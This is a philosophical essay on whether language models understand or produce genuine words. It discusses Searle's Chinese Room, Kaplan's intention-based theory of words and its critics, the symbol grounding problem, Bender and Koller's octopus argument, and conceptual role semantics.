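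The Churchlands thought that Searle's intuition about the room was unreliable. In a 1990 article for Scientific American, they agreed with him that the man and his rulebook don't understand Chinese, but compared his argument with a bad argument against Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Someone in a dark room waves a magnet, which should produce such waves, sees no light, and concludes that Maxwell was wrong. The psychologist Steven Pinker explained that the magnet makes waves too slow for us to see as light, and suggested that Searle had slowed down mental processes until we no longer recognise them as understanding.

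The analogy attacks the third premise. We can't show that syntax is insufficient for semantics just by looking at a little slow syntax and failing to see any meaning. Searle's 1980 article suggests the answer that electromagnetic waves are physical and have effects of their own, whereas formal properties have no causal powers except to produce the next stage of the program. His critics reply that a running program is physical too. I think the analogy shows that the Chinese room isn't a proof. But it can't show that programs understand, because physicists had independent evidence for Maxwell's theory, and no comparable theory connects computation with understanding.

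It is also hard to tell whether slowness matters. A person doing the arithmetic for a language model with a billion parameters, at one multiplication per second, would need more than thirty years to produce each word or part of a word. Daniel Dennett argued that something so slow couldn't be intelligent, because intelligence involves responding to the world in time. Maudlin understandably disagreed. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

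### Whose content does a machine have?

Searle held that the computer doesn't understand its symbols, and that its answers are about hamburgers only to the people who write the programs, type the questions and read the answers. This is called derived intentionality. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because our tools are extensions of our purposes, but we don't mean it literally. If you type "2 plus 2 equals?" and the computer prints "4", you are the one who takes the "4" to stand for a number.

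Dennett denied that human thoughts have a different kind of content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that all intentionality is derived. When we say that a person wants a hamburger, we are adopting a way of predicting what she will do, not describing an intrinsic property of her. If the same way of predicting works for a machine, the machine has beliefs and desires in the only sense that anyone does. Dennett also accused Searle of confusing the claim that one can't get meaning from syntax with the claim that one can't get *awareness* of meaning from syntax. The man in the room certainly lacks that awareness.

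Searle had already replied in 1980 to a similar view, the computer scientist John McCarthy's claim that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle said that the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that a theory that implies otherwise is therefore false. Dennett's view doesn't have to treat the two as equals, since we need to attribute far more beliefs to a person than to a thermostat to predict what they do. Another difficulty for his view is that predicting someone's behaviour by attributing beliefs to her seems to involve having beliefs about her. If having beliefs is only being predictable in this way, it isn't clear that we have explained what a belief is.

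Fred Dretske took a position between the two. He agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, and that we do the adding with their help. How a machine came to have its states plays no role in Searle's argument, but Dretske thought that a state has genuine content only if it has the right history, through natural selection or learning. Most machines lack that history, but an artificial system that learned in the right way could qualify, even if it were made of silicon.

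### From hand-written rules to trained networks

Most philosophers still agree with Searle about the room. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers and 100 questions, though not everyone answered every question. One question, listed in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, was "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" According to SelfAwarePatterns' *what philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), 67 per cent answered "doesn't understand" and 18 per cent "understands". The wording doesn't distinguish the man from the system, and someone who accepts the robot reply could also answer that the room doesn't understand. The survey took place in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, so the result doesn't show what philosophers think about current language models.

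In 2001, Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment because a program that could converse like a Chinese speaker was "science fiction". That objection is now out of date, but chatbots work differently from Schank's programs. Schank's team wrote the scripts by hand and could usually predict a program's short answers about restaurants. Nobody writes scripts for a language model, and its developers often can't predict what it will print.

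Once training is over, the model is still a program that someone could in principle carry out by hand. The person would look up a list of numbers for each piece of Chinese text, multiply and add for a very long time, and pick the next piece at random according to the resulting probabilities. They wouldn't learn any Chinese, so if Searle's original argument works, it works despite this difference. *ChatGPT (Feb 13 Version) is a Chinese Room* (2023) reached the same conclusion about an early version of the chatbot.

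Even before language models, the Churchlands and Andy Clark held that Searle was right about programs like Schank's but wrong about neural networks. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that such networks are empirical evidence against Searle, since they now recognise images much as brains do. But Searle allowed his room to give perfect answers and his water pipes to copy a brain exactly, so neither good performance nor resemblance to the brain can refute him without some further reason to think that it brings understanding. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* claims that the way language models achieve their fluency "fatally undermines" Searle's argument, but grants that this alone doesn't show his conclusion to be false.

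Part of the disagreement is about what the rulebook contains. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that even a long list of questions and answers would not be enough. People outside could ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers, such as four and thirty-seven, so the book would need a method for multiplying. It would have to contain general knowledge, and could then answer questions its author had never considered. This makes the systems reply more attractive, because a book that can do arithmetic is a better candidate for part of an understanding system than a phrasebook is. But it doesn't refute Searle, who had allowed for any program.

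*Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) instead gives the man less to work with, only a dictionary that lists how often one word follows another. The original rulebook could have included rules about which actions cause which effects, so we couldn't tell from its failure which ability was missing. The new version isolates word statistics. But it is a poor model of current chatbots, because a language model's probabilities depend on all the preceding text, and no dictionary of common transitions could have an entry for every text someone might type.

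*Large Language Models* (2023) criticizes Searle for relying on a notion of "real" understanding that he never explains. He thought he didn't need to, because it is clear that he understands English and that his car understands nothing. Such clear cases are enough to show that something can give good answers without understanding. They are less help in deciding whether something understands when it shares many abilities with an English speaker and has an internal structure quite unlike a car's.

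*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) applies the systems reply to language models, arguing that a system could understand language even if there is "only" a language model inside. Defenders of that reply had no real system to examine in 1980, but they can now point to contextual embeddings, which separate the noise sense of "racket" from the sports sense. Searle would presumably say that embeddings are just more numbers, as formal as squiggles. We can't settle the matter by asking the chatbot, because its training text included many people's opinions on the subject. In 2024 ChatGPT printed that it understood English words, and then, when asked about Searle, that it "doesn't truly understand meaning in the human sense".

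### Are the slips in Chinese?

Suppose the man hands out a slip with the Chinese sentence for "The customer didn't eat the hamburger." A reader outside can see that this answers her question. If the customer had finished every bite in the story, she could complain that the answer was false. She can do both even though the man doesn't understand Chinese. Searle's argument is about whether the man or the system understands Chinese, and one can accept all of it while holding that the slips carry ordinary Chinese sentences.

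Searle's own views seem to imply that the slips have meaning in Chinese. In his later reply to Knapp and Michaels, he held that the stanza the waves leave on the beach keeps its English meaning, and it would be odd if the slips didn't also keep their Chinese meaning. In 1980 he did write that a computer's symbols "don't symbolize anything", but he also said, more carefully, that they have no interpretation *as far as the computer is concerned*, which is compatible with their having one in Chinese. Stone and Stojnić use his remarks about doors and thermostats in a similar way. When Ezra Klein says that GPT-5 "found" camps for his children, the verb may be a metaphor, but his claim still depends on the names in its output referring to real camps.

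An intentionalist can accept that the slips are in Chinese. The people who wrote the rules knew the language and intended the man's symbols to answer questions in it, so perhaps the words on the slips depend on their intentions rather than his. This is plausible for a program like Schank's, whose programmers knew roughly what it would print, but less so for a language model, whose developers may not read the language it answers in.

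In a variation on the story, the man gets bored and doodles on a slip, and the doodle happens to have the same shape as the sentence about the hamburger. Many people would say that the earlier slip had a Chinese sentence on it and that this one doesn't. The man understands neither slip and means nothing by either, so the difference must come from something other than what he understands or means.

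## Kaplan's account of words and its critics

Kaplan's *Words* (1990) proposed a theory that could explain why the slip seems to have a Chinese sentence on it and the doodle doesn't. In his view, a mark is a particular word because the person who made it intended to pass on a word he had received from someone else, not because of the mark's shape.

Kaplan came to the subject through a puzzle about names. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for the evening star and the morning star, both of which are the planet Venus. "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, but "Hesperus is Phosphorus" was a discovery. Kaplan held that the content of a name is just the thing it names, so he couldn't explain the difference by giving the two names different contents. He suggested that the difference might lie in the words themselves, because one sentence uses a single name twice and the other uses two names.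 For this explanation to work, he had to say what it is to use the same word twice.

### Why a word is not a shape

What Kaplan called the orthographic conception treats a word as a string of letters, so two inscriptions are the same word if they have the same letters in the same order. He thought this suited typesetters but was wrong about language. Americans write "color" and Canadians write "colour", but these are spellings of the same word. The "base" that means "bottom" and the "base" that means "low" are different words, even though they are spelled alike. Pronunciation doesn't settle which words are the same either, since Canadians and Americans pronounce "schedule" differently.

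Kaplan proposed that a word is something that persists through time, as a person does, and that utterances and inscriptions are stages in its life. He imagined a Babylonian who sees Venus one evening and makes up a name for it. Other people learn the name and pass it on, and over the centuries its sound and spelling change until the Babylonian wouldn't recognise it. It is still the same name, just as Kaplan was the same person as the eight-year-old boy he no longer resembled. A word that nobody is using survives in people's memories. One can picture a word as a tree that grows from its creation. Words that nobody has created don't exist, so the world "is not brimming with unspoken words".

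In 1990 Kaplan wanted philosophers to stop talking about word types and tokens, because those terms suggested an eternal form that each token resembles. He later decided that the terms were harmless without the idea of resemblance.

Kaplan's theory implies that there are far more names than we usually think. His parents called him David in honour of David Hume, but he counted his own name and Hume's as different words, since one names Kaplan and the other names Hume, and different people introduced them on different occasions. The "David" in a book of baby names is different from both, a "generic name" that doesn't name anyone. If Kaplan is right, the problem of the two words spelled "racket" comes up whenever a chatbot prints a common first name.

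### Repeating a name

Kaplan imagines an experiment in which he says a name, such as "Rudolf", and the subject waits for a count of five and then repeats it. The subject gets a dollar for each success, so he is trying. Even if his voice is squeaky or a hearing defect distorts what he says, we would still say that he is repeating the name as well as he can.

Another subject, as a trick, ignores what he hears and utters names at random or recites a list he prepared earlier. If he happens to say "Rudolf" just after Kaplan does, he hasn't repeated the name, even if the sounds match as well as the honest subject's did.

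Kaplan concluded that an utterance is of the same word as an earlier utterance if the speaker has the right link to the earlier one, and he called this link "a matter of intention". Resemblance in sound is only evidence of the link. Something that sounds like "duck" is probably "duck", because people who make that sound usually intend to say "duck". But a speaker with filters on his ears and mouth could intend to repeat a name and produce a sound almost nothing like it. Kaplan thought that he would still have uttered the name, as long as he had the right link to it in his mind.

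Kaplan called the place where this connection is made the "black box" and admitted that he couldn't describe its workings in detail, but he did describe how people can store words correctly or incorrectly. His mother's doctor, Dr. Shapiro, sent her to a specialist who was also called Dr. Shapiro. She compared the two doctors' virtues, referring to each by name, and never noticed that the names sounded the same. On his account, she had stored two words and chose between them each time she spoke. A man who takes two people called John to be one person may instead have mixed their names together in memory. If he then says "John", there may be no fact about which name he has uttered, and Kaplan was inclined to think that the man has said nothing at all.

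The intention to repeat a word is much simpler than the intentions Grice described, because it doesn't require an audience, a plan to change anyone's beliefs, or even knowledge of what the word means. Someone who overhears a conversation about astronomy can ask "What is Hesperus?" and use the name for whatever the others were using it for. The man in the Chinese Room might therefore write Chinese words without understanding them, provided he takes the characters in his rulebook to be writing and intends to write the same ones. He has no such intention when he doodles. If he thinks of the characters only as patterns to draw, it is less clear whether he writes words on Kaplan's account.

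### What follows for a machine

The experiment doesn't show that a sound without an intention behind it is no word at all. The trickster fails to repeat the name he has just heard, but he still utters names, which he knows from elsewhere. To get a conclusion about machines, we have to add Kaplan's more general claim that every word we know is one we received from others or one we invented. The argument would then go as follows:

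1. A string of letters is an occurrence of an existing word only if whoever produces it intends to use that word.
2. A string of letters is a new word only if someone intends to introduce it, for example by naming a baby.
3. A chatbot has no intentions.
4. Therefore, if nobody else supplies the intention, a chatbot's output contains no words.

This conclusion is stronger than the claim that the output is meaningless. It implies that the "Madrid" on the screen isn't a name at all, not even one that fails to refer to anything. It also implies that the chatbot's "racket" is neither of the two English words with that spelling, so it isn't ambiguous between them.

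Kaplan didn't draw this conclusion. In 1990 he said in passing that he hadn't resolved how to think about words sent electronically or in Morse code. In *Words on Words* (2011), he still wasn't sure whether a DVD contains words, since nobody can read one without a machine. He was inclined not to treat this as decisive, because invisible ink can't be read without heat or ultraviolet light either.

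Kaplan came closest to discussing chatbots in a remark about monkeys. Suppose that everyone has forgotten *Hamlet*, no copies survive, and a million monkeys then type the same text letter for letter. Kaplan said he would regard this as a new work of fiction, with a new name for a new prince. Premise 2 seems to imply that the text would contain no names, since monkeys don't intend to name anyone. Kaplan was partly joking, and his point was that no continuous path leads from Shakespeare's use of "Hamlet" to the monkeys' typing. But he doesn't seem to have been applying a strict rule that words require intentions.

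A continuous path leads from people's uses of "Madrid", through the books and websites in the training text and the model's parameters, to a chatbot's screen. By 2011 Kaplan had come to emphasise this kind of continuity. He thought that people hear a word, store it in a "mental lexicon" and draw on it later, and that the word exists only as long as such storage and use continue. Even in 1990 he wanted to analyse the black box in terms of software instead of hardware or brain physiology. If storage and retrieval are enough, a language model might count as using words. But Kaplan still held that a speaker's intention determines which words she uses. In human speech the history and the intention nearly always occur together, so he had little reason to ask which of them matters when a machine has only the history.

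### Marks that nobody intended

Cappelen (1999), in *Intentions in words*, argued against explaining words by intentions long before he and Dever defended the view that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent. Miller (2025), in *Words Without Intentions*, describes one of Cappelen's arguments. Suppose someone writes "plant" on purpose, and an indistinguishable "plant" comes about by accident, perhaps without any human involvement. It would be strange if only the deliberate one were a word, especially since someone could use the accidental one to express the same meaning.

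Our inability to tell the two marks apart doesn't prove much, since a perfect forgery of a signature looks just like the real thing but isn't the person's signature. The point about use is more interesting. Cappelen held that we distinguish words from other marks for a reason, so the distinction should bear on what we can do with them. If we can use the accidental "plant" in every way we can use the deliberate one, there seems to be no reason to deny that it's a word.

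*What it takes to make a word (token)* takes this to commit him to the principle that a mark is an occurrence of a word if it can function as one, and objects that we don't classify other useful things this way. A fist-sized rock can serve as a weapon, a doorstop or a pestle, but it isn't already all of these if nobody has ever touched it. Likewise, if spilled ink on a board happens to look like "car wash", there are no words on the board until someone holds it up to attract customers.

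*Indexicals and the Metaphysics of Semantic Tokens* (O'Madagain 2014) gives a similar example, in which a factory makes restaurant signs that read "Please wait here to be seated". The stack of signs in the factory doesn't express an invitation to wait beside it. A sign starts to express an invitation when a restaurant manager puts it by the door and intends it to do so. O'Madagain calls his view "minimal intentionalism". It requires an intention, but the intention can come from someone who uses the marks and had no part in making them.

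The signs are a less convincing example than the spilled ink. Nobody in the factory is being invited to wait, but a worker could still notice that "seated" was misspelled on one of the signs, which suggests that the signs already have English words on them. Cappelen and Kaplan disagree about the words, not about whether a sign is used to make a request on a particular occasion.

A chatbot's output passes the test of use, since anyone can read "Madrid is the capital of Spain" on a screen and show it to a friend who wants to know. But so does any other legible text, including the stanza that the waves left on the beach. The test also doesn't distinguish homonyms. An inscription of "racket" could serve as either of the two English words, so it would always be both. Miller makes this objection to the view that shape alone determines the word. On that view, anyone who writes "I tied the bow" has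 produced every word spelled "bow".

### Is the account circular?

Cappelen also objected that Kaplan's account is circular. On this account, an utterance is an occurrence of the word "plant" because the speaker intended to utter the word "plant". But to know what she intended, we must already know what it is for something to be that word. Appealing again to someone's intention that it be that word would not explain this.

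In a 2005 article on the metaphysics of words, Peter Alward thought this was probably an oversight by Kaplan. *What it takes to make a word (token)* agrees with him and sketches a repair. The speaker intends her utterance to have a sound associated with "plant", along with that word's grammatical role and meaning. We can describe the sound, the role and the meaning without mentioning anyone's intention to utter "plant", so the account is no longer circular.

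However, the repair doesn't fit the rest of Kaplan's theory. He insisted that a word is not a spelling combined with a meaning, and supported this with a story about another Babylonian, who admires Venus in the evening and names it "Phosphorus" after the star that people see in the morning. He doesn't realise that they are the same planet. The two names sound the same, have the same grammar and name the same thing, but Kaplan counted them as two words because they began with two acts of naming. The repaired intention would be the same for both, so it can't determine which of them someone is using.

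Kaplan has a better way to escape the circle. The subject in his experiment can intend to repeat the name he has just heard. He picks it out by having heard it, so he doesn't need to define what makes something that name. A speaker can rely on the entry in her memory for a word she learned years ago. But then much of the explanation comes from the history of that entry, and a language model's words have a history too.

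The repaired account would also be harder for a machine to satisfy. Kaplan's original account requires a speaker only to intend to use a word she has received, but the repaired one also requires her to have an intention about the word's sound or spelling, its grammar and its meaning.

### Standards of the community

Hawthorne and Lepore (2011), in *On Words*, agreed with Kaplan that shape doesn't determine which word something is. They noted that the *Oxford English Dictionary* records twenty spellings of "color", eighteen of them obsolete. People can also say the word aloud, sign it or write it in Braille, and a sound shares hardly any form with a pattern of bumps. But they thought Kaplan exaggerated the importance of repetition and intention.

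When we talk, we rarely have in mind an earlier utterance that we want to repeat. Someone who has never encountered the word "baby" could learn that English has a word spelled b-a-b-y that means "infant", and then use it without ever having encountered it in use. On Hawthorne and Lepore's account, people form an idea of a word and later speak with an intention that involves this idea. The idea can outlast any memory of how they learned the word. Kaplan replied that he had never meant to deny this, and that his talk of repetition was only a rough description of how we store words and use them later.

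Hawthorne and Lepore disagreed with Kaplan about intention. They took him to hold that if someone intends to produce a word, then whatever comes out of her mouth is that word. They compared words with songs. A singer who intends to perform "Hey Jude" but confuses it with "Let It Be" has not performed "Hey Jude" at all, even badly. In the same way, someone who intends to say "dog" but only grunts hasn't said "dog", and someone who tries to copy "dog" but writes "god" hasn't written "dog".

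They therefore proposed that an utterance or inscription is an occurrence of a word only if it meets the relevant local standards for that word. The standards have to be local because words change. There could be a community in which "god" is an acceptable way to write the word we write as "dog". The relevant community isn't always the one nearby, since an actor who imitates a fourteenth-century speaker doesn't have to meet today's standards.

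Hawthorne and Lepore also doubted that "David" is a different word for each David. They suggested that we can instead talk about different uses of one name, since we normally say that John Donne and John Travolta have the same first name. Kaplan answered that this only replaces a long list of names with an equally long list of uses. The choice makes little difference for a chatbot, because something must still determine which use its "David" belongs to.

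Chatbots spell better than most people, so their output meets local standards. But meeting the standard is only a necessary condition for being a word. It excludes grunts but doesn't specify what else an acceptable mark needs, and the stanza on the beach was spelled correctly too. Hawthorne and Lepore also included intentions in their description of how people speak. They deny that an intention is enough to produce a word, but this doesn't imply that someone can produce one without any intention. They were pessimistic about finding a general criterion for when two utterances are of the same word.

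A footnote in *On Words* quotes a view that makes it easier to count machines as producing words. Ruth Millikan wrote in 1984 that a parrot that mimics the English word "hello" produces that word, and that a child who copies out "il pleut" without understanding it writes French. A Martian who happened to make the same sound would not be speaking French, even if he happened to mean that it was raining. On this view, producing a word depends on whether the sound comes from earlier uses of that word, and neither the parrot nor the child needs to intend much. Calling a language model a "stochastic parrot" would then concede that it produces words, even if it doesn't mean anything by them.

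### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan accepted the point about grunts. Suppose someone has had a bad accident and we ask for his name and telephone number. He tries to tell us, but all that comes out is a noise a bit like "row". He hasn't given his name and number, and he hasn't said "row" either, because he can't speak. The same goes for a dental patient who is too numb to ask for the beets. So intending to use a word is not always enough to use it, since the speaker must also be able to speak.

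Kaplan thought that this ability was a very low threshold, and that above it the speaker's intention determines which words she uses, however other people interpret them. The philosopher Philippa Foot once sent him a note in handwriting so bad that he could read few of its words, but it was still full of English words, and she knew which ones they were. A traveller whose dialect has drifted far from that of his hosts is speaking words even if they can't recognize them. And the Reverend Spooner, who supposedly told his congregation that God is "a shoving leopard", had said "a loving shepherd" but pronounced it badly. Kaplan also objected on moral grounds that if we apply the community's standards before we ask what someone intended, we blame foreigners and people with speech disabilities for our own failure to understand them.

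Foot and the traveller are not clear counterexamples. Hawthorne and Lepore had already allowed that a community can come to see which words bad handwriting contains, and Foot could have gone through the note with him. They had also said that the relevant community isn't always the local one, so the traveller may have to meet only the standards of the people he grew up with.

Kaplan and *On Words* do disagree about Spooner. According to Kaplan, *On Words* claims that Spooner said nothing at all. The published version says that he didn't say "loving", but that he did say "The Lord is a shoving leopard". This seems a better description than Kaplan's, since the story is funny because we hear the word "leopard".

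If Spooner said "leopard", he said a word that he didn't intend to say. Kaplan had admitted in 1990 that people sometimes say "Eleanor" when they mean "Harriett", and are astonished to hear the wrong name come out. He called such cases "exotic" and discussed them only in a footnote. But if the wrong *name* came out, then someone has uttered a name without intending to, and premise 1 of the argument about machines is false as it stands. Stojnić has since used speech errors of this kind to argue in detail against Kaplan.

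*What it takes to make a word (token)* also appeals to slips of the tongue, and replaces intention with knowledge. A sound is an occurrence of "Eleanor" if the speaker's stored knowledge of that name guides and explains how she produced it. This knowledge is tacit, so she needn't be able to put it into words. The proposal covers slips, as well as verbal tics, in which people utter familiar words without intending to. It excludes marks left by the wind because no knowledge of words guides their production.

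The proposal is about human speakers, but the same article briefly considers the Postmodernism Generator, a program that assembles random text from grammatical rules. It isn't clear that the program knows anything about English, even tacitly. Still, its output resembles English because a competent English speaker designed it that way, so the program might be a "derivative word producer".

A language model also seems to meet this description, although its designers supplied text and a training method rather than a grammar. It also seems closer than the Postmodernism Generator to having stored knowledge of words, because its contextual embeddings distinguish word senses. This may not count as knowledge, and the idea of a derivative word producer is only a suggestion. But on either account, a chatbot could produce words without intending to, while the waves still could not.

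### One sound, two words

An intentionalist might treat slips as a special case because they are mistakes. Miller gives an example in which nothing goes wrong, adapted from a case that Pavese and Radulescu published in 2023 as an objection to Grice's theory of meaning. They drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work from the 1980s on people who try to achieve two incompatible goals at once because achieving either would be enough.

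In Miller's version, a society has two castes, citizens and priests. Each has its own language, and speaking both is forbidden. A citizen secretly learns the priests' language, disguises himself as a priest and robs a monastery where members of both castes live. He tries to escape through underground passages but gets lost. Someone approaches in the dark, and he can't tell whether it is a priest or a citizen.

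The thief knows a sound that is a one-word question in both languages. In the priests' language it means "Where is the entrance to the library?", and in the citizens' language it means "Which way is the chapel?" Both buildings are near the way out, so either answer will help him. He makes the sound, and the stranger hears a question in his own language and answers it.

Miller argues that the thief has uttered a word but didn't intend to utter either the priests' word or the citizens' word in particular. If so, his intentions can't determine which word it was. Unlike the accident victim, he has no difficulty speaking, and the sound meets the standards of both communities.

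An intentionalist might reply that the thief intended to utter both words. Miller thinks this intention would be irrational, because speaking both languages is dangerous. Since the danger comes only from being caught, he adds another version, in which the sound means "Bring me only a glass of champagne" in one language and "Bring me only a glass of water" in the other. Nobody can sensibly intend to ask for only champagne and only water. He also appeals to the principle that someone who intends to do one thing and intends to do another is rationally required to intend to do both, so the thief can't rationally have two separate intentions either.

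The champagne example shows that the thief can't sensibly intend to make both *requests*, but Kaplan's theory is about which words someone intends to utter. People who make puns utter two words at once, as George Carlin did when he called atheism a "non-prophet organization". Kaplan accepted that people can do this, while Miller assumes, as he says is standard, that each token belongs to only one word. The thief picked the sound because it was a word in both languages, and it isn't obviously irrational for him to utter both words and hope that the stranger notices only one. If this is right, the intentionalist has an answer, though she must accept that the thief uttered two words when nobody heard more than one.

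She could instead deny that he uttered any word. The stranger would then have taken a mere noise for a question and answered it. Miller's objection that we could say the same about any successful conversation goes too far, because most speakers do intend to use particular words. Still, it is hard to believe that the thief said nothing, since he asked for directions and got them. Kaplan's remark about the man who has mixed up two Johns doesn't help here either, because the thief knows there are two words and does not confuse them.

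Another suggestion is that the thief uttered a word, but no word in particular. Miller thinks this is impossible, just as nothing can be red without being some particular shade of red. It is also implausible that the thief uttered a new, ambiguous word, because it would be unclear which language the word belonged to, and people could create words simply by intending to be ambiguous.

Perhaps the thief's intention was conditional. He intended to utter the citizens' word if the stranger was a citizen, and the priests' word if the stranger was a priest. Miller replies that intentionalists tell words apart by the intentions behind them, so a conditional intention would produce a third word. That doesn't seem to follow. Suppose a woman leaves her key under the mat for whichever of her two brothers arrives first. If Tom arrives first, she has let Tom in, as she planned to do in that case, and we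 don't need a third brother to explain her plan. Similarly, if the stranger is a citizen, the thief has uttered the citizens' word.

Kaplan wanted the speaker's intention alone to determine which word he utters. The conditional answer gives this up, because the stranger's language also helps to determine which word the thief uttered. If the figure in the dark turns out to be a statue, neither condition holds, and it is unclear whether the thief has uttered a word.

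Miller believes that the thief utters one particular word, but his article offers no theory of what makes it that word, and so no test for machines. His example does weaken one argument about machines, that a chatbot's "racket" can't be a word because nothing inside the program settles which of the two words it is. Nothing in the thief's mind settles which word he utters, and he seems to utter one anyway. But he knows both words, wants the stranger to answer him, and chose the sound for that reason. Someone who thinks a word needs some intention behind it, though not an intention to use that particular word, can agree with Miller about the thief and still deny that the chatbot has printed a word.

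## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

The thief in Miller's story knows what his word means in both languages because he has lived among people who ask the way to chapels and libraries. A language model trained only on text has never encountered a chapel, so some critics conclude that it can't have learned what "chapel" means, however well it uses the word.

### The Chinese dictionary

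In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of unfamiliar characters you look up leads to another, in what Harnad called a merry-go-round, and you never learn what any of them mean.

Scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, which is something like learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary. Harnad thought they succeed because they already have a first language and know a lot about the world. Someone learning Chinese as a first language from the dictionary would have neither, and he thought this was impossible. He also thought it was the better comparison for purely formal programs like the one in the Chinese Room. The symbol grounding problem is the problem of how the symbols in such programs could mean anything apart from what people read into them.

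Harnad's own proposal started with the senses. A system could store copies of the shapes that horses cast on its retina and compare them to tell one horse from another. To recognise a new animal as a horse, it would need to pick out the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these from examples. Once the system had connected "horse" and "stripes" to things in this way, it could learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then identify a zebra the first time it saw one. So a learner can learn most words from other words, as long as it learns some in another way.

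Ordinary text contains much more than a dictionary does, because it shows how people use words. In the 1950s the linguist Zellig Harris suggested that one could infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs. Millière and Buckner describe how later programs applied this idea by giving each word a vector and adjusting the vectors so that words with similar contexts ended up close together. With the vectors from Word2Vec, a program from 2013, simple arithmetic solves some analogies:

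*king* − *man* + *woman* ≈ *queen*

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, cite research that aligned the word vectors of different languages well enough to translate between them, without any prior information about which words corresponded. This suggests that an English speaker could work out much of what Chinese words mean from patterns of use. But matching Chinese words with English ones only helps someone who already understands English, so the result doesn't solve the harder version of Harnad's problem.

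### The octopus and the parrot

In 2020 Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. One can set it out like this, starting from their definition of meaning:

1. Meaning is a relation between the forms of a language and what people intend to communicate with them.
2. A model that learns only to predict text has access only to the forms.
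3. Nothing can learn a relation if it has access to only one side of it.
4. Therefore, such a model can't learn meaning.

They illustrated it with a story about two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands, who send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and after listening for a while it cuts the cable and sends its own replies. Unlike Searle's man, who followed rules that other people had written, the octopus has worked out the patterns for itself.

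Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked about objects it had never perceived, for example by asking how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly. One could defend the prediction by pointing out that the octopus has overheard only two people, while a model's training text includes a great deal about coconuts and catapults. Even so, the models' answers show that a system can talk sensibly about objects it has never perceived.

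The octopus would also fail if it had to pick out the coconut from a row of objects, however well it conversed. It knows which words tend to occur near "coconut", such as "brown" and "hard", but it doesn't know what those words stand for either.

In 2021, Bender and three colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", with "stochastic" referring to the random draw of each unit of text. They denied that the models intend anything and argued, as Piantadosi and Hill report, that a system that learns only to predict sequences can't access the intentions of the people who wrote its training text. The comparison arguably overlooks the fact that parrots want things. But Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a parrot's "hello", if it means anything, usually doesn't mean what the word means in English.

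Both arguments are about models trained only to predict text. Developers have since trained chatbots on people's rankings of their answers, and many models on images, so the arguments don't automatically apply to current systems. The word "parrot" also suggests copying. Language models can reproduce long passages from their training text, but Millière and Buckner argue that they also combine its patterns into new text.

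The third step of the 2020 argument is the weakest, because we often use effects to learn about things we can't observe. Piantadosi and Hill point out that one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements, since gravity produced those movements, just as people's concepts produced the text that models learn from. They also cite AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has never been given a zinc ion, but it often leaves a space for one in exactly the right place, with the surrounding parts of the protein arranged correctly. Text also carries traces of the world. For example, people tend to mention events in the order they happened, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered".

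An astronomer who fits an equation to her measurements of the moon knows what the equation describes. Someone who had only the numbers could find the same equation without knowing that it described the moon. A language model might likewise learn the structure of what people say about coconuts without representing coconuts. Whether this matters depends on whether meaning requires more than structure.

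### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill object that Bender and Koller assume, without argument, that reference is the key to meaning. Many meaningful expressions refer to nothing. There is no king of San Francisco, but we can work out that one would live in the Presidio, a grand old part of the city. We also understand the phrase "an accordion the size of an aphid", though nobody has made one.

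Piantadosi and Hill's main example is "postage stamp". Stamps could be made of glass or be bigger than a house, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. Nobody who learned the term considered all these possibilities, so Piantadosi and Hill infer that the things it refers to can't determine the concept. On their account, a stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. The concept depends on other concepts, such as payment, and changes with them. When credit cards became a way to pay, people didn't have to learn separately that they could buy stamps with them.

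This is a version of conceptual role theory, on which a concept gets its content from its relations to other concepts. Another example is the equation *F* = *ma*. Most people who use it can't say what forces and masses ultimately are, but their thoughts about them are still meaningful because they know how force, mass and acceleration are related. On this view, a model that assigns a high probability to people putting stamps on letters already has part of the concept of a stamp, though Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that it has the whole concept. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and compare the octopus to people who didn't yet know that water is H₂O.

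The comparison overstates how much the octopus has in common with people who knew no chemistry. They could still drink water and point to it, whereas the octopus has no such connection with anything the castaways talk about. The stamp example shows that we can understand a word without having considered everything it could apply to. But people who understand "stamp" can usually recognise a letter, or somebody paying for something, so the example doesn't show that a whole vocabulary could be meaningful if none of its words had a connection of this kind.

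### "And" and the AND-gate

Logical words are the best case for conceptual role theory, because "and" doesn't name anything. Many of its defenders say that the meaning of "and" is given by two rules of inference:

- From "It is raining" and "It is cold", taken separately, you may infer "It is raining and it is cold".
- From "It is raining and it is cold", you may infer either part.

If using "and" in accordance with these rules is all it takes to mean *and*, and a language model does so, its "and" has the same meaning as ours.

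*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* accepts the theory for the sake of argument, and also accepts that models follow the rules. Hattiangadi and Schoubye still deny that a model's "and" means anything. The rules are only templates, they argue, until we specify what can go in the blanks. If the blanks contain claims that can be true or false, the rules describe *and*. But an AND-gate, a simple electrical component, has the same structure:

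| Input A | Input B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | high |
| high | low | low |
| low | high | low |
| low | low | low |

"High" and "low" here are voltages, but the table would also describe lamps that are bright or dim. Having this structure doesn't make an electrical panel express the thought that two things are both true.

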